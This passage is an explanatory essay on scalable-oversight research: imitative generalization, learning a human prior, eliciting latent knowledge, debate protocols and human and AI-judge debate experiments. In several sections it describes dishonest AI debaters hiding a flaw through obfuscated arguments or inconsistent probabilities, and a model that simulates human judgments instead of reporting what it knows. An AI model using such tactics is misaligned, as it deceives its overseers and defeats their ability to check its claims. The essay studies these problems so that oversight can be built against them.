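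Christiano and colleagues next suggested imitative generalization. Instead of doing science, developers would search directly for Z, the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. The resources needed would then be closer to those of gradient descent. However, the method only helps if people can use the Z it finds, and even then Z might not mention diamonds.

Barnes illustrates the difficulty with a blind person who has to label photographs from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to go through each image pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a common size for image classifiers, contains 150,528 colour values, so the instructions would be extremely long and the labeller would almost certainly make mistakes. Sighted people do this without noticing. Nobody has a comparable sense for proteins,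 and Barnes thinks it is much less clear how developers could help a person understand instructions about protein folding. Some experts might learn such patterns through practice, but other people would still have no written account of them to judge.

### Useful patterns that look wrong

Even when a pattern can be isolated, people may reject it although it predicts well. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues studied patterns of this kind in image classifiers. Suppose there are two classes, with label y equal to 1 or −1, and a feature f assigns a number to each image x. The feature is useful if

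E[y · f(x)] > 0,

so that on average its sign agrees with the label. It is robustly useful if the average remains positive after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed to each image. Ilyas and colleagues were interested in features that are useful but not robust. Tiny changes that people can't see are enough to reverse them.

To show that classifiers learn from these features, they altered ordinary photographs very slightly, so that an existing network would assign each one a different, randomly chosen class. They then labelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the training set was nonsense, with dogs labelled as cats or ships. Yet a new network trained on it correctly labelled about 63% of ordinary test photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing would get 10%. The alterations therefore contained real information about the classes that people could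 not see in the pictures.

The networks were small and are now several years old, but the experiment shows that relying on a human prior can make a model less accurate. Raters would probably consider a rule based on invisible textures as silly as the snow rule, and rejecting it would lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. They would also have a good reason to reject it, since someone who could alter the photographs could reverse the rule's answers without anyone noticing.

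The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, asks whether these features are proper objects for science or only artefacts of how networks process images. An artefact can still be informative. Lens flare in a photograph is not an object in the scene, but someone who knows how it arises can use it to work out where the sun was. The distinction matters most when conditions change, because a feature that depends on a particular camera or image format may disappear when the equipment changes, and tests on photographs from the old equipment won't reveal this. Rejecting everything unfamiliar will therefore lose some real discoveries, while accepting everything that passes a held-out test will sometimes let in spurious features like snow.

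In engineering, people can often test a strange idea without deciding in advance how plausible it is. NASA's Space Technology 5 spacecraft flew in 2006 with an antenna that looked like a bent paper clip and had been designed by an evolutionary algorithm. *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2025) describes a computer search through possible arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts. Some of the unfamiliar layouts it found did better in simulation than the best designs by human experts. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that if his students had brought him a design like that, he would have called it ridiculous.

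Those detectors exist only in simulation, and the simulator uses accepted physics. The experts' intuition about which layouts would work was therefore wrong, but their theory was good enough to correct it. Someone who knew only about cars would be worse off with fast electrons, because they would have built a simulator with the wrong formula.

### A conjecture that specialists believed

In 2026 an AI system overturned an expectation that mathematicians had held for decades. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives

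n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The term added to 1 in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, in the sense that the added term must always shrink to zero.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

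The mistaken belief had been reasonable. Nobody had substantially improved on Erdős's grid in nearly 80 years, and mathematicians had proved that the conjecture holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026), Timothy Gowers recalls that the conjecture implied another one, about the number of distinct distances, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had since settled. He took this as a sign that the unit distance conjecture would turn out to be true as well.

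That inference is sound, given the prior probabilities. If U implies V and someone proves V, Bayes' rule raises the probability of U from P(U) to P(U)/P(V). For example, if U had a probability of 0.7 and V had a probability of 0.8, the probability of U rises to 0.875. Gowers says he thought the probability that the conjecture was false was "quite low" and never thought of trying to disprove it. He believes most people shared this view.

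The prior misdirected the search. Thomas Bloom thinks mathematicians spent most of their effort trying to prove the conjecture because Erdős believed it. Even someone looking for a counterexample had reason to give up on the right idea. Erdős's grid uses a number system called the Gaussian integers, and Sawin explains that the most natural generalization replaces them with another fixed number system. Every such system gives the same bound, so the choice seems not to matter. The model's construction works because it uses a sequence of number systems of increasing degree, a measure of their complexity. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample with systems of bounded degree. He had considered increasing the degree, but found the approach "scary" because it takes a lot of time and often fails.

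Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that it had spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. Gowers suggests that an AI system can try hard to prove unlikely statements because wasted time is less of a problem for it. A better prior might also explain the model's behavior, but Gowers's explanation is simpler. A system that can test many improbable ideas doesn't need an accurate prior to find the occasional true one.

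The mathematicians changed their minds quickly once they had the proof. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, says he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Suppose someone had given the conjecture a 1 in 20 chance of being false, and thought experts were 1,000 times more likely to accept a disproof if it was false than if it was true. Once experts accepted the disproof, the odds that the conjecture was false would rise from 1:19 to 1,000:19, a probability of about 98%.

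The result also changed what people looked for. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists "The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers", by Bloom, Sawin and two others, among the work that followed the result. The ten advances themselves, from August, include a disproof of another old conjecture, Connes's rigidity conjecture, under which certain groups are uniquely determined by algebras built from them.

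### Checked proofs and plausible claims

Specialists could abandon their prior because they could check the result by reading a few pages of argument. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

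Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. They count 78 counterexamples (21%). The 21% figure does not measure how often mathematicians' priors are wrong, because specialists may have had no firm opinion about many of the statements the model refuted. The model also solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it tried, and those it solved may not be typical of the rest.

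OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that OpenAI revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Leech and colleagues point out that some repairs are normal in new mathematics, but a reader who judged the papers by how plausible they seemed could easily have missed the sign error.

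Such a reader might also reject a correct paper. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. His reaction is good evidence that the paper was badly written, but much weaker evidence that the proof was wrong.

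Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, avoids both mistakes. If a proof passes, each step follows from the ones before it, whether or not a person finds it natural. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors. Certificates can also take a lot of work to produce. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had written in Lean before.

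A certificate doesn't show that the computer checked the right statement. Someone has to compare the formal version of a problem with the original, and according to Leech and colleagues, no one had confirmed that the two matched for these results by 10 October. OpenAI's earlier work shows why this comparison matters. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that in September the company announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.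 If so, anyone who studied the paper to learn why the checked proof works was studying the wrong argument.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit researchers had long assumed on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. It released the model's output, so experts can check it for mistakes and may have to give up another widely held belief. OpenAI also said the model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous piece of mathematics. It has kept that 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the committee releases the proof, mathematicians can judge the claim only by how plausible they find it and how much they trust OpenAI.

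## Can AI assistance extend a human prior to ideas no human can read in full?

In the plain version of imitative generalization, people read Z and judge it themselves, so Z can contain only what a person can take in. No program can check whether a background model is plausible in the way that Lean can check a million-line proof nobody has read. Christiano thought forecasts made with plain imitative generalization would be human-level only "in a fairly restrictive sense", since someone who had spent years practising on D would beat a forecaster with a few pages of notes. He also wanted the method to do at least as well as an ordinary network on new cases from the same distribution as D, because otherwise developers would have a reason to use the network.

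He proposed keeping the formula but using a much richer Z, a better Prior(Z) and a better P(y | x, Z). People would still make the judgments, but with help from debate or amplification. In amplification, AI assistants split a question into parts, and keep splitting them until a person can judge each one.

Suppose Z is a library of several thousand books about epidemics. The question x is how many hospital beds a city with few older residents will need if 30,000 people catch a certain disease. One model answers 900 and cites a passage that puts the share of patients who need a bed at 3%. Its opponent answers 450 and cites another book, which limits the 3% figure to cities with many older residents and halves it elsewhere. The judge reads the two passages and chooses 450, unless the first model finds a third that changes the answer. The judge does not assess whether 3% is correct, because the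 task is to say what follows if everything in Z is true. After many such debates, a network can learn to predict the judge's verdicts.

The debaters could cite D directly instead of using a library. Barnes objects that if a model knows something only because it learned from a huge data set, a debate about it might need branches as large as the data set, and might need them again for the next question. With Z, the method has to produce the summary only once.

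### Why the prior is harder to judge than a forecast

*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a forecast may depend on only a small part of Z, just as a person identifying one dog needs only the descriptions of similar dogs. But the prior is the probability that everything in Z is true, so it is zero if any two books in the library contradict each other, even if neither is relevant to hospital beds.

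A large Z also gets a tiny prior even when it contains nothing doubtful. If Z makes 1,000 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. If the statements are paraphrases of one another, the chance is still close to 0.99. For a Z with a million statements, these two cases differ by about 10,000 points in the search, which is as much as the instruction to copy a network's answers gained by predicting D slightly better. So a rater who judges each statement correctly on its own could still reverse the choice of Z by misjudging how the statements depend on each other.

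Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this difficulty in a comment to Barnes. He had no idea how to assign a prior to a conjunction of many big claims about the world, even in theory, and he doubted that splitting up the problem would help, because the parts may interact in arbitrarily complicated ways. Barnes replied that people would have AI assistance and would only need to say whether a change to Z makes it more or less plausible. She wasn't sure how serious the difficulty was.

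Comparing two versions narrows the question. If the new version adds one statement s, the ratio of its prior to the old version's is P(s | Z), the probability of s given everything in Z. But the rater still has to know whether anything in the library counts against s.

Ngo also objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, which he considered the main reason we need science. Barnes answered that nobody has a better prior than the best one a person can produce with AI assistance. If people with that assistance decide that a network's prior is better than theirs, they can adopt it. This is right, but it relies on them recognizing when the network's prior is better.

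### Similar statements and hidden inconsistencies

In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Geoffrey Irving explores what it would take to compute the prior of a very large Z. He imagines Z as a network rather than a long block of text. The network would produce statements on request, preferably with probabilities, and could explain the terms it uses, such as "fluffy".

Such a network could produce endless variations on one statement, such as "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "A husky is a big, fluffy dog that is very similar to a wolf." If each variation has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them are true is also about 0.9. Adding the unrelated statement that tomatoes are usually red, also at 0.9, reduces the joint probability to about 0.8. These cases are easy, but a network can also move from huskies to tomatoes in small steps, with each statement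 closely related to its neighbours and the first unrelated to the last. There is then no natural place to divide the statements into independent groups.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment in which Bowman and colleagues did roughly this with an early language model. The intermediate sentences were nearly always grammatical and often stayed on topic. But in one sequence, "I can't do it" came immediately before "I can do it". If Z included both as claims without probabilities, its prior would be zero.

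People manage everyday versions of this problem by arguing from a few statements at a time. Irving therefore asks whether the probability of the whole of Z could be computed from the probabilities of small groups of n statements. He calls this the n-way assumption. Taken literally, it is false, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die:

| Three statements about the number rolled | Probability of each | Probability of each pair | Probability of all three |
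|---|---|---|---|
| It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 1 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

A judge who sees only single statements and pairs can't tell the two rows apart. A dishonest debater could cite the pairs in the second row as evidence that all three statements might be true together, even though they can't be. Similar examples exist for groups of any size.

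Here the honest debater can answer by listing the four possible rolls. The worrying cases are those where the shortest correct answer is too long for the judge. Irving thinks an approximate version of the assumption might be enough if developers knew how it fails and left a safety margin. He compares this to numerical software, which rounds its numbers. A proven bound on the rounding error holds for every input, even one chosen by a very intelligent adversary, but nobody has proved such a bound for statements about the world.

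Shah thought ordinary debate might already be enough. In his example, one debater puts the prior of Z at 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other says the second number should be 10⁻¹¹. They split the disputed half again and continue until they disagree about a single sentence. A billion sentences would take about 30 splits.

At the end, one debater claims that "a husky is a type of dog" has a probability of 0.99 given the rest of Z, because nothing else in Z affects it much. The opponent can quote a single passage that does affect it, but if the evidence is spread thinly over thousands of passages, no short quotation will show the problem. Shah replied that any debate with a large library has this difficulty. Irving answered that debate may let people check some kinds of question but not others. He had thought about what these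 debates would look like and still didn't know, which he took as some evidence that no suitable procedure exists.

A model's answers can also be inconsistent across debates. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 genes causes a disease, and a model gives whichever gene is under discussion a 5% chance of being the cause. Each answer sounds cautious, but the 1,000 probabilities add up to 50 when they should add up to 1. Irving calls this strategy lying "via normalization". A procedure that estimates the prior of all of Z could catch it by sampling. The average probability over all 1,000 genes must be 0.1%, so an average of 5% across 100 randomly chosen genes would reveal the inconsistency. Irving thinks imitative generalization might add this sort of check to debate, if someone can work out the details.

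Evan Hubinger, who published Irving's notes with his own comments, suggested letting debaters report what the same model would say about other questions. If a model supports one economic policy by assuming that supply responds strongly to prices, and another by assuming that it doesn't, its opponent could put the two answers side by side. Hubinger admits that some inconsistencies may be too spread out to show to a person.

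### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

So far the debaters have known where the weak points are but had trouble showing them to the judge. Sometimes the honest debater can't find them either. Barnes identified this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time.

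A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains an actual factor. Her opponent knows that at least one range does, but not which, so he picks one at random. She then divides that range into ten, and so on. If only one range contains a factor each time, his chance of picking it in all five of the first five rounds is 1 in 100,000. The final claim that reaches the judge will almost certainly be true, so the dishonest debater wins, even though both debaters know that the number isn't prime.

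A dishonest debater could defend a bad Z in the same way. If one book in a library of a million is false and nobody can find it, a debate that narrows down to a single book will nearly always end at a true one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the mistake. The prover splits her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches a question a person can judge, and the prover earns rewards for correctly predicting which way the estimator is wrong. In a simple version of the prime example with 100 ranges, the estimator gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. If the prover can't tell which range contains the factor, she will usually pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only one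 percentage point, so she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

They prove that, on average, the estimator can keep a dishonest prover's reward low with only moderately more computation than she uses. However, their bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is about a billion when q is 10, so q has to stay small. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier preprint, whose main theorem defined one of its conditions wrongly.

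That condition is stability, and it limits which true claims an honest prover can defend. Suppose each part of an argument has at most a probability ε of having its answer changed. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that the overall conclusion changes is then at most ρ · ε, for every ε. If two thirds of a set of studies support a drug, the conclusion that most of them do is stable, with ρ = 4, because at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse it. If the conclusion depends on every part being true, changing one part reverses it. The protocol may reject a correct argument of that kind, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of safety.

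### What stability means for the prior

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater splits her claim into parts and gives an answer for each. Her opponent can win at once by showing that the split is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part. He doesn't have to know which part is false. In the studies example, if the first debater is lying about the overall conclusion, at least a quarter of the studies she lists as favourable must not be, so a random choice from her list finds one of these at least a quarter of the time.

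If the argument has d levels, each with sensitivity at most ρ, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that probability is 1 in 64, and developers can repeat the debate until they are nearly certain to catch a false answer. This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does, which should make training easier.

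Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. This is a problem for the prior because the claim that all the statements in Z are true has the highest possible sensitivity, which is n for a claim with n parts that must all hold. If 99 shelves each hold 99 books of 99 statements, Z has 970,299 statements, and finding a single false one by debate takes about as many human judgments as checking them all.

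Developers could get around this by debating a less sensitive question, such as whether the statements in Z are plausible on average. They would have to limit how many points Z can lose for any one statement, perhaps to five, so that no single statement changes the answer much. Debate could then estimate the average from a sample. But Z would also lose only five points for an impossible statement, and could regain them by predicting D slightly better. In the SmartVault, one false statement about when to trust the camera could be enough to lose the diamond. So the approximation seems acceptable for a library whose errors are small and independent, but dangerous if a single error can do great harm.

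All these proofs assume that people answer the small questions at the end correctly. If the judge shares a mistaken prior with everyone else, the debate will reach the mistaken answer even when it works as designed. Experiments are needed to find out whether real judges do well enough.

### From a library to a network's weights

A library that matches everything a network learned from D might be far too long to write down. Christiano first proposed leaving it unwritten and having a second model produce any requested part, such as the trillionth word. He doubted that plain text would work and preferred a tree in which each complicated object refers to slightly simpler ones, down to pieces a person can read. To search through possible libraries, a computer would adjust a short numerical code from which the second model generates the text. The search would return this code, so people could read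 the chosen Z only by asking the second model about it.

A commenter asked whether this brings back the original problem. The assistants are themselves networks, and if they train on questions from D and then help people with D*, their inductive bias determines how they behave on the new questions. Christiano replied that developers should train separate assistants on samples of D*, or train one set on both D and D*, and never use assistants trained only on D to help with D*. The assistants then don't have to generalize from D to D*, but their training on D* depends entirely on human supervision, because D* has no labels.

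In the same discussion, Christiano later moved away from the vast library, writing that Z would probably have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network trained on D. That network's weights already summarize D, and Z only has to compete with them, so he expected Z to be about the same size. He chose to start with the case where people have plenty of time to examine something that large, and to address limited time later. Irving also thinks Z will probably end up as a set of weights.

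Barnes suggests that such a Z might be a network with notes attached, for example that neuron 327 indicates dog ears and that the last neuron indicates a husky. With these notes, the blind person in her other example could label photographs, because the network would detect the visual features and the person would reason about ears, tails and fluffy coats. The developer would search for weights and notes together.

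The notes could be false without losing any accuracy on D. For example, every husky in D stands on snow, so someone could label a snow detector "husky detector". Barnes wants people to use their prior to catch such errors from the structure of the network. If a detector for white ground can activate the "husky detector" without any signal from ears or fur, people can reject the note as implausible. This works when the network breaks down into parts that people have names for. She isn't sure what notes would let a person understand a large network well enough to access all the knowledge in it.

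At this point, as Barnes noticed, the proposal closely resembles microscope AI, an idea from the researcher Chris Olah in which people train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves without running the network as an agent. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if Z has to look like the network's weights, imitative generalization may become a version of microscope AI. Developers would still have a reason to think in terms of priors, since a plausible explanation of a network can be wrong and they would need a way to choose between explanations. But most of the work would then be in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, rather than in searching over texts.

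### When the best model has no diamond

The Z that predicts best might still contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and Christiano and colleagues consider several ways this could happen. An AI might describe the world as atoms where people see solid objects. It might also use higher-level concepts than ours, predicting the course of a society without representing what any individual wants. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's concepts don't fit any level of description that people would recognize. Large language models already contain some internal structures that researchers understand and many that they don't.

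They compare the situation to receiving the source code of a simulation of our universe, with enough computing power to run it. A civilization might need tens of thousands of years to work out the code's rules unaided. But people who could watch the code produce a picture of themselves walking around might find the parts that correspond to familiar things much sooner.

AI assistants could propose such a correspondence, for instance that the diamond is in the room exactly when two numbers in the model are equal. Someone then has to decide whether the proposal is right. Testing it on simple scenes won't be enough, because a human simulator passes the same tests. Debate may not help either, because it has to end with a question the judge can answer, and no one can tell by looking at two numbers whether they represent the diamond.

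Developers might prefer the simplest correspondence that passes. This can work while the AI's model is small, because a direct translator only has to define a few human concepts in the AI's terms, whereas a human simulator has to model how people draw conclusions. But the length of the human simulator depends only on people, while the translator can get longer as the AI's model grows. Suppose the human simulator takes a million bits and the translation of "diamond" takes 100,000. Developers who prefer the simplest correspondence would then get the translation, but if a larger AI describes diamonds so indirectly that the translation takes ten million bits, they would get the human simulator instead. Christiano and colleagues tried other penalties, including one on computing time, and found possible failures for each, though they thought some deserved more research.

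### Do people only need to reach a threshold?

These difficulties might matter less if people need only a basic level of ability, beyond which assistance can extend their reasoning as far as they want. Computers have such a threshold, since a machine that can do a few simple operations can run any program, given enough time and memory, and adding operations only makes it faster. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano asks whether large enough teams of people could carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is permanently beyond human understanding. He wants an assisted person to be better informed than any simpler computation, so that learning what the computation "believes" would give the person no reason to change their answer.

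Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that whether debate works depends partly on facts about people, such as how well they judge arguments and whether training improves their judgment. They proposed studying these questions before the AI systems exist, by having people play the debaters.

A threshold can certainly arise from the way errors combine. Suppose an assisted person answers a question by splitting it in two and combining the answers. For each half, three independent attempts take a majority vote, and each attempt splits its half in the same way. The person makes a mistake in a fraction s of all steps, and a mistake anywhere in the final combination spoils it. If e is the error rate for the smaller questions, a vote is wrong with probability m = 3e² − 2e³, so the error rate for the larger question is

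1 − (1 − s)(1 − m)².

If s is 2%, the error rate levels off at about 2.3%, no matter how many times the question splits. If s is 8%, the error rate reaches 71% after seven rounds. The threshold is just under 5%, so a modest difference between two judges can determine whether assistance keeps helping however many rounds there are or makes things worse.

But the calculation assumes that the three attempts fail independently. As with averaged ratings, extra attempts don't remove a mistake that everyone shares, so people might be above the threshold for careless mistakes and below it for shared biases. The calculation also assumes that an honest assistant chose how to split the question, whereas the debater in the prime example chose a split designed to hide the flaw. Reaching the threshold also doesn't give people concepts they lack. A person who can follow any argument about two numbers in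 a model still needs a way to recognize that those numbers represent a diamond.

### Systems that already learn in words

Researchers have built small systems with some of the same parts. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Kevin Ellis (2023) has a language model propose hypotheses in English, then weighs each one by its likelihood and a prior estimated from human judgments. One test is a game in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and judge which others belong with them. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, the hypotheses might include "even numbers" and "powers of two". If the examples are drawn at random from the set, the likelihood favours the powers of two by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, because the range contains 50 even numbers and only six powers of two starting from 2. The prior has to rule out odder sets that also contain all four examples,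 such as the powers of two except 32.

This is close to a small-scale version of the search for Z, and it shows that developers can fit a prior over sentences to people's judgments. But each hypothesis is one short sentence that anyone can read in full, so Ngo's and Irving's difficulties don't arise. Ellis also aimed to predict what people conclude, which is easier than finding truths they would miss.

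Other researchers improve an AI system by rewriting its instructions and leaving its weights alone. In *GEPA* (ICLR 2026), Agrawal and colleagues have a language model read records of its own attempts at a task, describe what went wrong and revise the prompt. They report that this can outperform reinforcement learning that changes the weights, with far fewer attempts. The resulting prompt is text that people can inspect, which is what Christiano wanted Z to be.

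The method selects prompts by how well they perform, which corresponds to using the likelihood without the human prior. In the husky example, "look for snow" would score as well as a description of the dog. A developer could read that instruction and delete it, or have people rate candidate prompts for plausibility during the search. Even then, a network applies the finished prompt to new cases, so its interpretation of the words on D* still depends on its own inductive bias and not on how a person would read them.

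## Does assistance bring human judgments closer to the truth?

Researchers can test assistance on questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. The researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score about 50%.

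### Debates in front of human judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had 21 human judges answer two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The AI systems, based on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, had the full text. A tool marked every quotation that matched the text, and the researchers told the judges to trust only the marked quotations.

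In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges with strong beliefs, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were skeptical of it. The judges assessed claims before and after questioning either two AI debaters or an AI consultant. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. All the AI systems were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite.

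The newest experiment gave the AI systems no such advantage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue for true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Claude had only its general knowledge, which was presumably greater than that of the 507 participants. About half of the participants started with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one.

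| Subject | What the AI systems had | Accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread stories | The full text | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims | Reference sources | 61% (consultancy group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| Little-known technologies | General knowledge | 51% (consultancy group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

With the stories, debate brought judges close to the 89% scored by other people who could read the text. But these judges lacked only the text, and a debater could give them the part they needed by quoting the right passage. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

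Consultancy did not help with the COVID-19 claims because judges often believed the consultant when it was wrong. Let *a* be how often judges end up with the consultant's answer when it is right, and *b* how often they do so when it is wrong. If the consultant is right half the time, their accuracy is

½ + (a − b)/2.

In Rahman and colleagues' results, *a* is about 84% and *b* is about 63%, which gives an accuracy of about 60%. Judges who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue against it kept that answer only 49% of the time. By this formula, accuracy doesn't improve if greater persuasiveness raises *a* and *b* equally.

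In a debate, greater persuasiveness can help the side defending a falsehood as well as the side defending the truth. Khan and colleagues tested its overall effect on AI judges by generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive ones. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent. With these stories, the truth was easier to argue for than a falsehood when an opponent could reply.

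In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and skeptical judges. Mainstream judges' final scores were 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, which is the figure given in the abstract, but about half of that difference arose because consultancy made them less accurate. For skeptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Judges remained overconfident after both procedures, though less so after debate.

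The improvement in the technology experiment is statistically significant but hard to interpret. The debate group began at 41%, below chance, so replacing every answer with a coin toss would have raised its expected score to 50%. Only the 8 points above 50% are evidence that judges could tell which side was right, and with roughly 90 judges (inferred from the percentages), that margin could be luck. The statements also came from the researchers, and no outside expert had verified them.

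Combining judges gave a better result. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debates to 65% after. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Developers could also keep only the judgments people feel sure about. With the stories, dropping judgments below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining judgments were correct. With the technologies, the same cut-off gave an accuracy of only 74%.

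All these judges were choosing between two answers, and a person can change an answer without changing the beliefs behind it. Carro and colleagues tested for a deeper change by asking some judges about a different statement on the same topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed might read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for them, and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This test matters most for human priors because it concerns what people find plausible in general. Judges got 58% of these questions right, the same as for statements they had seen debated, and the researchers take this as a sign that the correction carried over. But this is one of the weakest results, because the margin of error runs from 49% to 67% and these judges may have been guessing.

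### When the judge can see everything

If debate works mainly by revealing hidden text, it may not help when the AI is better at reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine sets of questions, with weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. It helped little or not at all on subjects such as mathematics and logic, where everyone had the same information.

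Kenton and colleagues also let the AI system choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer, so *a* and *b* were about the same. Training on those verdicts would reward the system's mistakes as much as its correct answers. When an opponent argued against the system, judges rejected its wrong choices much more often and its right ones only slightly more often.

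In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge who can see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model gave a verdict. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher than under consultancy, which has no critic. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The score averages performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

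The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. If the judge does have to check objections, that would be a problem for imitative generalization, because a rater who could check every objection to a background model would hardly need the critic.

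It is also unclear how well results from AI judges apply to people. In the technology experiment, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. None of the three small open models improved significantly. These models could probably answer many of the questions correctly already, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

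### Critiques, evidence and verdicts

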